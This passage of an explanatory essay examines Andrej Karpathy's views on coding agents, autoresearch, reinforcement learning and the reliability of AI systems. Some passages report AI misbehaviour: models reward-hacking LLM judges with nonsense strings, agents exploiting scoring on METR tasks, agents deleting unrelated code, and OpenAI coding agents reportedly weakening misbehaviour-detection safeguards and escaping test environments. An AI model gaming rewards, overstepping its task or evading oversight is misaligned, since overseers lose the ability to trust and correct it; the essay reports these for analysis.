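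On 26 February he went further, writing that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", though with "a number of asterisks" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). He said the models now produced better work and could keep going through long tasks. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* describes his example, a dashboard for analysing video. He typed a description in plain English, and the agent worked for 30 minutes, solved the problems it ran into and delivered a finished program. He said this would have taken him a whole weekend three months earlier.

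Other programmers noticed the jump at about the same time. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, attributed it mainly to Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, used with Claude Code. Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, also dated the turning point to November, and said a different model became the best five times that month. Karpathy's dates are slightly later, perhaps because he took a few weeks to learn what the new models could do.

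Karpathy's February statement that agents basically didn't work before December supports his October criticism of the ones he used for nanochat. It is harsher, since in October he had also praised those agents. He had not foreseen how soon they would improve, which raises the question of whether his ten-year estimate is too long.

### Autoresearch

In March 2026, Karpathy gave an agent a version of the project that earlier agents had failed at. *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) describes a system that experiments on a small language model overnight. The agent changes the code that defines and trains the model. The program then trains the model for exactly five minutes and measures how well it predicts text that was not in its training data. The agent keeps the change if the score has improved and discards it otherwise, then tries another. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100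 while the owner is asleep. The owner writes the agent's instructions but does not edit the code.

Karpathy let the system work on nanochat for about two days. The agent made around 700 changes to a small, 12-layer model and found about 20 that helped, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026). These improvements added up when he combined them and also worked on a 24-layer model.

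nanochat has a leaderboard for how quickly eight GPUs can train a model that outperforms GPT-2, which took OpenAI 168 hours in 2019. The table combines the project's own page, *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), with later results from gu-log and RepoPilot.

| Date in 2026 | Hours to beat GPT-2 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | Starting point |
| 2 February | 2.91 | Less precise but faster arithmetic |
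| 5 February | 2.76 | More text processed before each update |
| 4 March | 2.02 | Different training data |
| By 11 March | 1.80 | Autoresearch, first round |
| 14 March | 1.65 | Autoresearch, second round |

The first round cut the time by 11 per cent. According to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026), it also revealed oversights in code that Karpathy had tuned himself. In one case, the network's attention mechanism lacked a scaler, a number that controls how strongly the network concentrates on the most relevant earlier tokens. Together the two rounds saved 0.37 hours. The change of training data, which Karpathy credits to himself and another contributor, had saved twice as much.

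Some programmers objected that this was mostly ordinary automatic tuning. Engineers have long had software that searches for good settings, such as how much to change the weights at each step, and the critics thought that software would have found most of the agent's improvements faster. Karpathy conceded that the agent tended to stick to tuning without more specific instructions. For the second round, he told it to look for ideas in another project, modded-nanogpt, and it then wrote new components for the network, some of which helped.

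That second round is the best evidence against Karpathy's complaint in October. He had told Patel that models knew about published techniques but couldn't fit them into his program, and five months later an agent was fitting them in. But the agent was still borrowing ideas from a source Karpathy had pointed out, so the round doesn't show that agents had become good at writing code that nobody had written before.

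Autoresearch also limits the harm from an agent's poor judgement by discarding changes that don't help, which made up about 97 per cent of those in the first round. A programmer who had to reject 680 suggestions to find 20 good ones would soon go back to working alone. Karpathy's published version also runs on a single GPU, with no distributed training, so an agent using it never has to deal with the code for sharing updates that had caused so much trouble. Its results therefore don't show whether a newer agent would have left his routine alone.

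The method worked elsewhere. Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the online shopping company Shopify, used a variant on Liquid, a template program that hundreds of people had been improving for 20 years. After about 120 experiments, Liquid ran 53 per cent faster on Shopify's benchmarks. Willison, who reported the result, thought it would have been impossible without Liquid's 974 automated tests, which could detect when a change broke something. Fortune (2026) reports that Lütke also ran autoresearch overnight on one of the company's AI models.

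### The faults that remained

Karpathy's January post, in which he described handing most of his coding to agents, also contains a long list of complaints. A discussion started by the user bigwheels (2026) on the programmers' forum Hacker News includes the passage in full. Karpathy advised anyone with code they cared about to watch the models "like a hawk". He wrote that they no longer made simple syntax errors but did make subtle conceptual ones, as "a slightly sloppy, hasty junior dev" might. Their most common mistake was to make a wrong assumption on the user's behalf and carry on without checking it. They also didn't ask for clarification, point out inconsistencies or object when they should have, and they were still a little too eager to please.

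They also still wrote too much code. A model might produce 1,000 lines for a job that needed 100, and when Karpathy asked whether there was a simpler way, it would agree and immediately cut the code down. So it could write the short version but didn't recognize when it should. Sometimes it changed or deleted code and comments unrelated to the task because it didn't understand them well enough. These problems continued even though he had tried to prevent them with instructions in the file that Claude Code reads at the start of each session.

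Karpathy had made many of these complaints in October. An agent assuming he wanted DDP is an example of a wrong assumption made on his behalf, and bloat appears in both lists. The faults had evidently become rare enough, or easy enough to correct, that he came out well ahead by using agents. He called them a "net huge improvement" and found it hard to imagine going back. But an employer who had read only the list of faults might not have guessed that the agents had improved.

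By April, Karpathy said he couldn't remember the last time he had corrected an agent. In the same interview, though, he said that reading the agents' code sometimes gave him "a little bit of a heart attack" because, although it worked, it was full of copied passages and awkward structures that would break easily. According to Dubach's summary, nothing fundamental prevents AI companies from training models to have better taste.

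Karpathy gave an example of a mistake that a person still had to catch, from his restaurant menu app, MenuGen. Customers signed in with a Google account and paid through Stripe, a payment service. The agent matched payments to accounts by email address, when it should have given each customer a permanent ID within the app. If someone signed in with a personal address and paid with a work one, the app couldn't connect the payment to the account, though a test that used the same address for both would have passed.

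## Why he did not expect reinforcement learning to close the gaps

Karpathy did not expect reinforcement learning (RL) to remove the agents' faults. He told Patel that "reinforcement learning is terrible", and that everything before it was much worse. By October 2025 companies were already using RL in mathematics and programming, rewarding the attempts that succeeded. If a similar approach could fix the agents' faults, companies could train them on plenty of office work for a year or two, and an estimate of ten years would be strange.

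### One reward for every token

In Karpathy's example, a model solves a maths problem in three of a hundred attempts, and RL reinforces everything in those three, including the mistakes. One of the three might contain a page of work based on the false assumption that a triangle has a right angle, followed by a correction and a fresh start. Because the final answer is right, RL reinforces the false assumption along with the correction.

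The simplest version of the algorithm is REINFORCE, which *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) traces back to 1992. After an attempt, it changes the weights like this:

θ ← θ + η × r × (∇log π₁ + ∇log π₂ + … + ∇log πₙ)

θ stands for all the model's weights, and the arrow means the result on the right replaces their old values. The attempt has n tokens. The model gave the first token a probability of π₁, the second a probability of π₂ given the first, and so on. Each ∇log π is the direction in which to shift the weights to make that token more likely. The learning rate, η, is a small number that sets the size of the shift, and r is the reward, here 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

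*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains that the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns that product into the sum in brackets. The sum may have thousands of terms, but a single reward, r, multiplies them all. The false assumption about the triangle therefore gets the same reward as the step that solved the problem. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

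Tokens that receive the same reward do not all change by the same amount, however. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) shows that the push on a token is proportional to 1 − π, where π is the probability the model gave it. A token given a probability of 99 per cent gets a fiftieth of the push of one given 50 per cent. Training therefore hardly changes most of the routine text in an attempt and acts mainly where the model could easily have written something else. That removes some of the waste Karpathy complained about, but the decision to treat the triangle as right-angled was probably one of those places, so it would still get a relatively large push.

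### Sucking supervision through a straw

Karpathy said that reinforcement learning amounts to "sucking supervision through a straw". The model may work for a minute and produce thousands of tokens, but it gets only one outside judgment, at the end, which the algorithm then applies to the whole attempt.

Patel, in *bits per sample*, gives a formula for the most that a pass-or-fail result can teach on average, where p is the chance of passing:

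−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When p is 3 per cent, a pass is surprising and carries about 5 bits of information, while a fail is expected and carries only 0.04. Because fails are far more common, the average is 0.19 bits per attempt, or about 0.00002 bits per token if each attempt is 10,000 tokens long. The hundred attempts together yield at most 19 bits from a million tokens, barely more than it takes to specify one token from the model's vocabulary.

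Toby Ord made a similar calculation a week before the interview came out, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimated that pre-training provides about 3 bits of information per token for most of the training run. By his estimate, RL provided less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens on the reasoning problems of the time, and perhaps 1 bit per million on agent tasks that take a person an hour or two. This makes it hard to train agents for office work with RL, because longer jobs produce more tokens for each reward.

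People evidently learn differently. Patel gave the example of a woman who starts a business and finds out ten years later whether it has succeeded. By then she has learned an enormous amount, very little of it from the final result. Karpathy said that a person who solves a problem reviews the solution and decides which parts went well, and that nothing in current LLMs did this. He had seen attempts in papers, but none that convincingly showed it working at the scale of a leading laboratory.

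Mowshowitz doubted that people are so different. He thought they do use RL for intellectual tasks, but more cleverly. He called a human-like review "super doable" and offered to work on it for at least $100 million.

### Judges that nonsense can fool

Patel asked why laboratories didn't score each step. Karpathy replied that a final answer is easy to check because a program can compare it with the correct one, but there is nothing to compare a half-finished solution with. Many laboratories were therefore using another LLM to judge how well the model being trained was doing.

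RL finds whatever earns a high score, and a judge model with billions of weights will always give high scores to some absurd answers. Karpathy described a training run in which the reward suddenly jumped to the maximum, as if the model being trained had solved all of mathematics. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". This string had not appeared in the judge's training, and the judge happened to give it full marks. Karpathy thought engineers could train against such a judge for 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000.

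Developers can add "dhdhdhdh" to the judge's training data with a score of zero. But the new judge will have weaknesses of its own, and Karpathy said there were infinitely many. He thought they would probably become harder to find after several rounds of retraining, though he wasn't sure. Mowshowitz agreed that fixing them one at a time would fail, and said the system would need to detect automatically when it was exploiting one.

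Karpathy had already objected to learned rewards in August 2024, when he wrote that RL from human feedback can't run for long before the model learns to game the reward model, which is trained to predict people's preferences. The Chinese company DeepSeek came to much the same conclusion when it built its R1 reasoning model. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek tried scoring intermediate steps and gave up, partly because it is hard to define a step or tell whether one is correct. It also found that using a model to score the steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

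### A chatbot with three jokes

Another obvious fix is to have the model review its own work, write down what it has learned and train on that. Karpathy objected that a model's outputs are "silently collapsed", meaning that each one looks fine but they vary little. He said ChatGPT knows only about three jokes, which a user may not notice until they have asked for several. Similarly, ten reflections on the same book chapter may each look sensible but be nearly identical.

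Training on such material makes the problem worse. Suppose a model tells one of three favourite jokes 90 per cent of the time, and another joke once in 5,000 attempts. In a sample of 1,000 jokes, about 900 will be favourites, and there is an 82 per cent chance that the rare joke won't appear. A model trained on that sample will tell the rare joke even less often, so the joke is less likely to appear in the next sample.

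Engineers could reward the model for variety, but Karpathy expected it would then use very rare words or make up its own language. He also suspected that companies had little reason to try, because most of what customers pay for doesn't need variety. A programmer with a broken sign-up form, for example, wants one good fix. The lack of variety becomes a problem later, when the company wants the model to generate its own training data.

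Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published later that October, reports an experiment that supports the warning. The researchers trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, on its own answers, and it got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. They suggested that any finite batch of answers differs slightly from what the model would produce on average, and that these differences build up. This drift is a different problem from a loss of variety, so it is a separate reason to be careful with self-generated data.

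Mowshowitz thought the whole problem looked very much like a "skill issue", and he would have tried many things. The sleep-like training method described earlier partly supports his view, since most of its benefit came from practice material the model had generated.

### How many advances are missing

Karpathy still preferred RL to the earlier method of training models to imitate people. According to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning*, he expected this kind of RL to "continue to grow substantially", but thought real breakthroughs would need ways of learning that nobody had yet properly invented.

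In the interview he predicted a major change in the algorithms, based on models reviewing their own work, and said "we need three or four or five more, something like that". He didn't say what the others would be, so it is hard to tell when one has arrived, and the number adds little to his intuition that the remaining work would take a decade.

### Averaging and well-aimed information

Karpathy's description leaves out how well averaging works. Most laboratories use a variant of REINFORCE called GRPO, which compares each attempt with others at the same problem. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the formula, which subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If three attempts in a hundred succeed, each token in a successful attempt gets a score of +5.7 and each token in a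 failed one gets −0.18.

Suppose that a third of both the successful and the failed attempts contain the same useless detour. It will typically appear in one successful attempt and 32 failed ones, which gives +5.7 and −5.6, so the detour gets almost no reinforcement. A step that really helps might appear in all three successes and only ten failures, for a total of about +15, so it is reinforced far more than the detour even though no one has labeled either step.

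With so few successes, chance still matters. The probability that all three successful attempts contain the detour is 1 in 27, and the detour then gets about +11, nearly as much as the helpful step. Over thousands of problems, such accidents mostly average out. But averaging can't remove a bad habit that regularly accompanies success. If long, rambling attempts succeed more often because they include more checking, the algorithm will reward the rambling too.

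Averaging also does nothing when every attempt fails, because they all get the same score. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports training a model to rewrite search questions, in which the model learned nothing from the 18.34 per cent of groups of attempts that earned no reward. Patel's formula suggests choosing problems that the model solves about half the time, since each result then gives one bit of information, five times as much as when the model succeeds 3 per cent of the time. He thinks this is why self-play has worked so well in games, where an equally good opponent keeps the chance of winning near half.

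In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), the AI researcher Beren writes that he once accepted Ord's reasoning but could not reconcile it with the results. RL often produces strong gains in as few as ten steps, far faster than it would if only the amount of information mattered. He argues that this is because most of what a model learns in pre-training is irrelevant to the task, whereas the single bit from RL indicates whether the model succeeded. He points out that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts provides a training signal on every token but works less well than RL.

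This is a good answer to the straw argument, and Ord had partly anticipated it. He warned that his figures were upper limits and that much of the internet, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is hardly worth learning. But Beren concedes that RL can only make changes that contain little information. It can sharpen a skill the model already has to some degree, but it couldn't teach a language from scratch. Ord expected a related weakness, that RL would bring deep gains on the tasks companies chose but few unexpected gains elsewhere. An agent that programs very well but is wrong about driving to the car wash fits that prediction rather well.

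### Newer ways to assign credit

The most successful attempt to score every token has been on-policy distillation. A student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model calculates the probability that it would have written each token itself. Training then makes the student less likely to write tokens to which the teacher gave a low probability. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to having a chess coach grade every move, and ordinary RL to learning only who won.

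In one example, the answer to a question about ice cubes in a frying pan was zero, because they would melt. The student treated it as plain arithmetic. The teacher heavily penalized the words that began the wrong line of reasoning but did not penalize the wrong answer itself, which followed from that reasoning. This closely resembles the kind of review that Karpathy said LLMs lacked.

Distillation can take much less computation than RL. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from the Qwen3 team, which used 17,920 GPU hours of RL to bring a small model to 67.6 per cent on the AIME'24 mathematics test. Distillation brought it to 74.4 per cent in 1,800 hours. In the lab's own comparison, the student model matched an RL-trained teacher in 7 to 10 times fewer steps than RL took. It also came close to its teacher after training on 5,120 graded answers to a single problem, so a model can learn a lot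 from its own answers if something else grades them.

But the method needs a better model to act as teacher, and a company training the best model in the world doesn't have one. The method also tends to settle on one of the teacher's ways of answering instead of copying the full range, so a chatbot that tells only three jokes probably won't learn more this way. jianyuh's blog post *On Policy Distillation* (2026) describes research that found the token-by-token version brittle on long tasks, which matter most for agents.

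Written criticism is another way to give a model more feedback on each attempt. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), a system that received comments on its earlier failures needed fewer than half as many training steps as one that received only scores.

Judges have improved too, mainly because researchers now give them a rubric, a list of specific things to look for. For its V4 models, DeepSeek has the model being trained also act as the judge, and uses RL to improve its judging. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calls the resulting scores "highly robust". A judge that keeps changing may well be harder to exploit than a fixed one, but a judge that shares its weights with the model being trained could also share its blind spots. *PaperGym* (2026), a paper on training models to write research plans, still lists exploiting such blind spots as one of the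 two main problems with rubrics.

### New methods or more of the same

Two months after the interview, Karpathy said that most of the progress of 2025 had come from doing more reinforcement learning, the method he had called terrible. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the result, so there is no LLM judge to fool and companies can generate new problems almost without limit. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) argued that such rewards are objective enough to allow much longer training. In a passage that Willison quotes, he wrote that models had stayed about the same size while companies ran "a lot longer RL runs".

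AI companies had plenty of room to spend more on reinforcement learning. In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Raschka puts the cost of training DeepSeek's base model at around $5 million and the cost of turning it into R1 at another $294,000. A company could spend ten times as much on the second step and still spend less than it had on the first.

The evidence from 2026 is more mixed, at least for the Chinese companies that publish their methods. DeepSeek combined more than ten specialist models into V4 using on-policy distillation, which replaced a stage that had used RL. But it still trained the specialists with RL, using GRPO with settings close to its earlier ones. The largest V4 model has 1.6 trillion weights, more than twice as many as its predecessor. Kimi (2026) introduced its K3 model, which has 2.8 trillion weights, as part of a "sustained push at the scaling frontier". The leading American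 laboratories disclose much less. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, finds it unclear whether models have become much better at learning from each example, and thinks companies have mostly given them broader and better data.

Coding agents therefore became useful to Karpathy without the three to five advances he had asked for, or at least without any that their makers have announced. He underestimated how far a crude method could go when a program can check the work. His doubts are more convincing where no program can. A company can test a million bug fixes automatically, but it still has no reliable way to score a million slide presentations or a podcast producer's decisions about silence.

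## Reliability and the comparison with self-driving cars

Karpathy said many of his intuitions come from self-driving cars, which drove perfectly in demonstrations many years before anyone could depend on them. If agents follow the same course, a good coding session in 2026 is poor evidence of when an employer can stop checking the agents' work.

### From a demonstration to a product

Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself on roads in 1986. Almost three decades later, Karpathy took a faultless ride around Palo Alto that made him think the technology was imminent. A friend had arranged it at what is now Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent. Karpathy told Patel the ride was in "2014 or something like that", but in his June 2025 talk he said 2013, which is probably right because he gave that date without hedging.

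One good ride is weak evidence of reliability. If a car drove faultlessly on only half its trips, half of its first-time passengers would come away as impressed as Karpathy was. To be 95 per cent sure that a car succeeds on at least 99.9 per cent of its trips, someone would have to watch about 3,000 trips in a row without a failure. The people giving a demonstration can also choose the route and the weather.

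Karpathy is now "extremely unimpressed" by demonstrations. He trusts one a little more if he can try it himself, but a product still has to handle situations that nobody anticipated. He thinks the gap between a demonstration and a product is widest where mistakes have serious consequences, as in driving.

### The march of nines

A system that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine of reliability, a system that works 99 per cent of the time has two, and so on. "Every single nine is the same amount of work," Karpathy said. He called this the march of nines.

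He gave no derivation for the rule. Each nine should be harder than the last, because engineers fix the common faults first, leaving the rare ones. They need about 1,000 trips to collect 100 failures at one nine, 10,000 at two and 100,000 at three. The work per nine can stay constant only if their tools and their fleet of test cars improve about as fast as failures become rarer. That may have been true at Tesla, where customers' cars supplied more and more data, but it need not be true elsewhere.

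Karpathy said his team at Tesla got through "maybe three nines or two nines" in about five years, though he said he didn't know the exact number. That is 1.7 to 2.5 years per nine. At that pace, adding the four nines needed to go from 90 per cent to 99.999 per cent would take about 7 to 10 years. Karpathy didn't present this calculation himself, but it shows how his time at Tesla could have led him to expect a decade.

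The result depends heavily on the target reliability. No intern is 99.999 per cent reliable, and an employer would be delighted with one who got 99 assignments out of 100 right. Going from 90 to 99 per cent would take only about two years at Tesla's pace. The march of nines would take a decade only if agents need to be far more reliable than the people they replace, or if they started far below 90 per cent. The second assumption is reasonable for long tasks.

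### How errors add up

Suppose an agent has to take 50 steps to file an expense claim, and one wrong step ruins the claim. If the steps are independent and equally reliable, the chance of success is the reliability of one step raised to the 50th power.

| Reliability of each step | Chance of completing all 50 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

An agent can therefore look competent at every step yet almost never finish the job. Raising the success rate of each step from 90 to 99 per cent might be hard to notice in a short demonstration, but it turns a useless agent into one that succeeds more often than not.

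The steps in a real task are not independent, and this can help the agent. Suppose it misunderstands one request in ten and gets every step of that request wrong, but makes no mistakes on the other nine. It is still right on 90 per cent of steps, but it now completes 90 per cent of its tasks instead of 0.5 per cent. Some evidence suggests that agents' failures do cluster. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. An employer could learn which tasks to give such an agent, but having it retry the tasks it always fails would not help.

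Agents can also correct themselves. If an agent gets 90 per cent of steps right first time, and notices and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective reliability is 99 per cent per step. Coding agents have tests that reveal many mistakes, and they can undo a bad change, whereas a self-driving car can't undo a collision. But some mistakes in office work are also hard to reverse, such as sending a payment to the wrong supplier.

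### METR's time horizons

METR measures an agent's reliability by its 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that the agent is predicted to complete half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and times them, then has the agent attempt each task six times. It fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to task length, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. The agent usually works several times faster than the expert, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it runs for two hours.

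GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of only 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Horizons have grown quickly since then. Cotra predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

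One can convert these horizons into nines. Suppose an agent is equally likely to go wrong in any minute's worth of work. If its 50 per cent horizon is h hours, its chance of completing a task of t hours is

2^(−t/h)

To complete 90 per cent of one-hour tasks, the agent needs a horizon of 6.6 hours. For 99 per cent it needs 69 hours, and for 99.9 per cent, 693 hours. Each additional nine requires a horizon about ten times as long, which is 3.3 doublings. If horizons double at regular intervals, the agent will gain nines at regular intervals.

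The march of nines is therefore compatible with exponential progress, although people often use the two ideas to argue for opposite conclusions. The real disagreement is about how long each doubling takes. (Karpathy was also talking about work, not time. If companies keep increasing their spending on AI, they can get through the same amount of work faster.)

GPT-5's figures suggest that a constant failure rate is too simple an assumption. At a constant rate, GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon would have been 44 minutes, but it was 25, so the agent failed on short tasks more often than the assumption implies. A logistic curve, the type METR uses, can fit both the 50 and 80 per cent horizons. On that curve, each further nine of reliability requires a horizon about 17 times as long, or just over four doublings.

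The next table shows the time per nine calculated both ways. Cotra says horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, or roughly every seven months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 as about 129 days, with a 95 per cent interval of 104 to 158, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November update.

| Source of the doubling time | Doubling time | Years per nine, constant failure rate | Years per nine, GPT-5's curve |
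|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2019–2025 | about 7 months | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Metavert, since 2023 | 129 days | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Faisal, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The long-run trend is surprisingly close to the pace Karpathy saw at Tesla, which was 1.7 to 2.5 years per nine. Someone who trusted that trend in October 2025 would have had no reason to think he was too pessimistic about the pace. At the newer rates, four nines would take about four to six years instead of seven to ten.

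### How far to trust the horizons

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error matters less for the table, which uses only the doubling times and the shape of the curve.

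The longest tasks are the weakest part of the data. The January version of METR's test had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). For Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra gives a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Metavert adds that reviewers checked runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16 per cent illegitimate, because the agent had exploited the scoring instead of doing the work.

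Doublings may also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier progress was easy, but the gains since GPT-5 are all on longer tasks, where difficulty rises steadily with length.

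No one has measured time horizons at the higher nines of reliability. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because it would need many more very short tasks. Extending GPT-5's curve gives a 99 per cent horizon of about half a minute. Assuming the same gap between reliability levels, GPT-6 Astra's would be eight or nine minutes. Neither figure deserves much confidence, given what Fithian found about short tasks, but they show how different being able to do a week's work is from doing it dependably. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow about as fast as those at lower reliability, and the 50 and 80 per cent trends have so far been very similar.

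When Patel suggested measuring progress towards AGI by task length, Karpathy was tempted to reject the question because he regards AI as a continuation of ordinary computing. He preferred to ask how much of the economy's work AI could do. METR also warns against reading too much into its time horizons. Its tasks are self-contained and a program can usually score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire who doesn't know the project, much like Karpathy's intern, at least in the first week.

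### Reliability on real work

OpenAI's figures for its own researchers' tasks are much lower than METR's. In October 2026 its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help and, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 per cent in March. A model that could complete half of all week-long tasks should complete a much larger share of these shorter ones.

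The novelist and investor Ramez Naam (2026) tried to measure the difference in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google to find the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time. Faisal gives the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 at Google. Naam's extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, or roughly six to nine hours. He inferred those estimates from the models' scores on a general capability index, not from METR's tests, so part of the gap could come from the conversion. Some of the tasks in the companies' data may also have been impossible even for a perfect agent.

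Even so, the method alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. METR found a similar weakness when it added tasks that require judgement. Faisal says METR asked models to design tests of AI that it could use in its own research, and its staff found none of the tests good enough. The best attempt, by Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

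The speed of progress on real work is harder to estimate. With the two curves used above, OpenAI's gains between March and October amount to one nine every one to two years. The logistic curve, which gives the faster rate, also fits better. With a constant failure rate, the success rate would have dropped from 46 per cent to 21 when tasks became twice as long, but the October figure was 35. These rates are rough because, as OpenAI cautions, its researchers may have changed what they gave the agents. If the rates held, agents would complete 99 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided by about late 2028 to late 2030, well within Karpathy's decade.

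### Patel's objections

Patel doubted that agents would take as long as self-driving cars. Engineers had spent much of that time teaching cars to see and to understand unfamiliar situations, such as a person waving traffic down a side road. Language models already have much of that understanding. He compared putting an existing model to work in a new field to taking a working self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

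Karpathy wasn't sure how much came without extra work. He said the models were still fallible and had many gaps, and he didn't think they generalised to new situations as well as the comparison implied. Patel has been closer to right about computer use, since agents overtook people on short tasks within months. But the gap between METR's tests and OpenAI's own work suggests that agents still lose a good deal of reliability when they move to a new setting.

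Patel also raised the common argument that self-driving took so long because a crash can kill someone, while most software errors do little harm. He said a human driver makes a mistake about every 400,000 miles, or every seven years. Those figures don't quite agree, since few people drive 57,000 miles a year, but either one is a very high standard. Karpathy had already argued that serious software has the same problem, because one error can expose the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. He called the possible damage "almost unbounded". He made an exception for vibe coding, in which someone lets a model write a program without examining the code.

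Patel then noticed that Karpathy's case was stronger than it first appeared, because agents write code constantly. Someone who drives an hour a day takes about seven years to reach 2,500 hours. A company running 1,000 agents at once would reach that total in an afternoon, so even a very rare mistake would happen often.

The events of 2026 support both of them. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to detect bad behaviour by AI, and that California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from test environments. Software failures can clearly have serious consequences. But companies adopted coding agents on a huge scale even though the agents made many more mistakes than anyone would accept from a car. Unlike a passenger in a self-driving car, a programmer can check what the agent has done before it takes effect.

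Patel's last objection was that expanding a robotaxi service requires more cars, whereas serving another customer with a model costs little beyond the computing. Karpathy agreed. "Bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world," he said, and he expected industries to adapt much faster as a result. This is a large concession about how quickly a reliable agent would spread, but it doesn't change how long engineers would take to make one reliable.

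He still expected laws, insurance and public opinion to slow agents down. In San Francisco, protesters had disabled driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, and he wondered what the equivalent would be for agents.

### Waymo in 2026

Karpathy wouldn't accept that self-driving had taken a decade, because he thought it wasn't finished. He said Waymo had very few cars, lost money on them, and relied on more remote staff than passengers realised. "In some sense, we haven't actually removed the person," he said. He suspected the cars avoided some parts of a city because of poor phone signal, then admitted he knew nothing about Waymo's system and was making this up. He also thought Tesla's approach would expand more easily, but he used to run that work, so his opinion warrants some caution.

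Karpathy was right that the fleet was small. In February 2026 Waymo said it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. It used about 3,000 cars, roughly one for every 100,000 vehicles on American roads. That is a real business, but Karpathy would call self-driving finished only when people stop learning to drive, and it is nowhere near that point.

His suspicion about remote drivers looks wrong. Waymo told a US senator the same month that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars in the fleet. They could have been driving only a small fraction of the cars at once, and Waymo says they respond to requests from the cars, which drive themselves. People are still involved, as he said, but each supports dozens of cars, which is far more automation than the five AIs per supervisor he imagined for office work.

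The claim about money is harder to check because Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, reported Waymo's results together with those of other ventures. Waymo raised 16 billion dollars that February, which shows that investors were willing to fund its expansion but not that its rides made a profit.

How long self-driving took depends on what counts as finished. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, about seven years after Karpathy's perfect ride. If finished means that nobody needs a driving licence, work has gone on for forty years since the truck at Carnegie Mellon and still isn't done.

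## How he arrived at ten years

Karpathy said his ten-year estimate was partly intuition. His years at Tesla had taught him to expect long delays, but he did not calculate the estimate from that experience. Patel said he had no idea whether a problem such as continual learning should take 5, 10 or 50 years, and asked Karpathy why he had settled on a decade. Karpathy replied that he had been in AI for about 15 years, long enough to hear many predictions and see how they turned out, and he felt that the remaining problems were hard but could be solved. "If I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me," he said.

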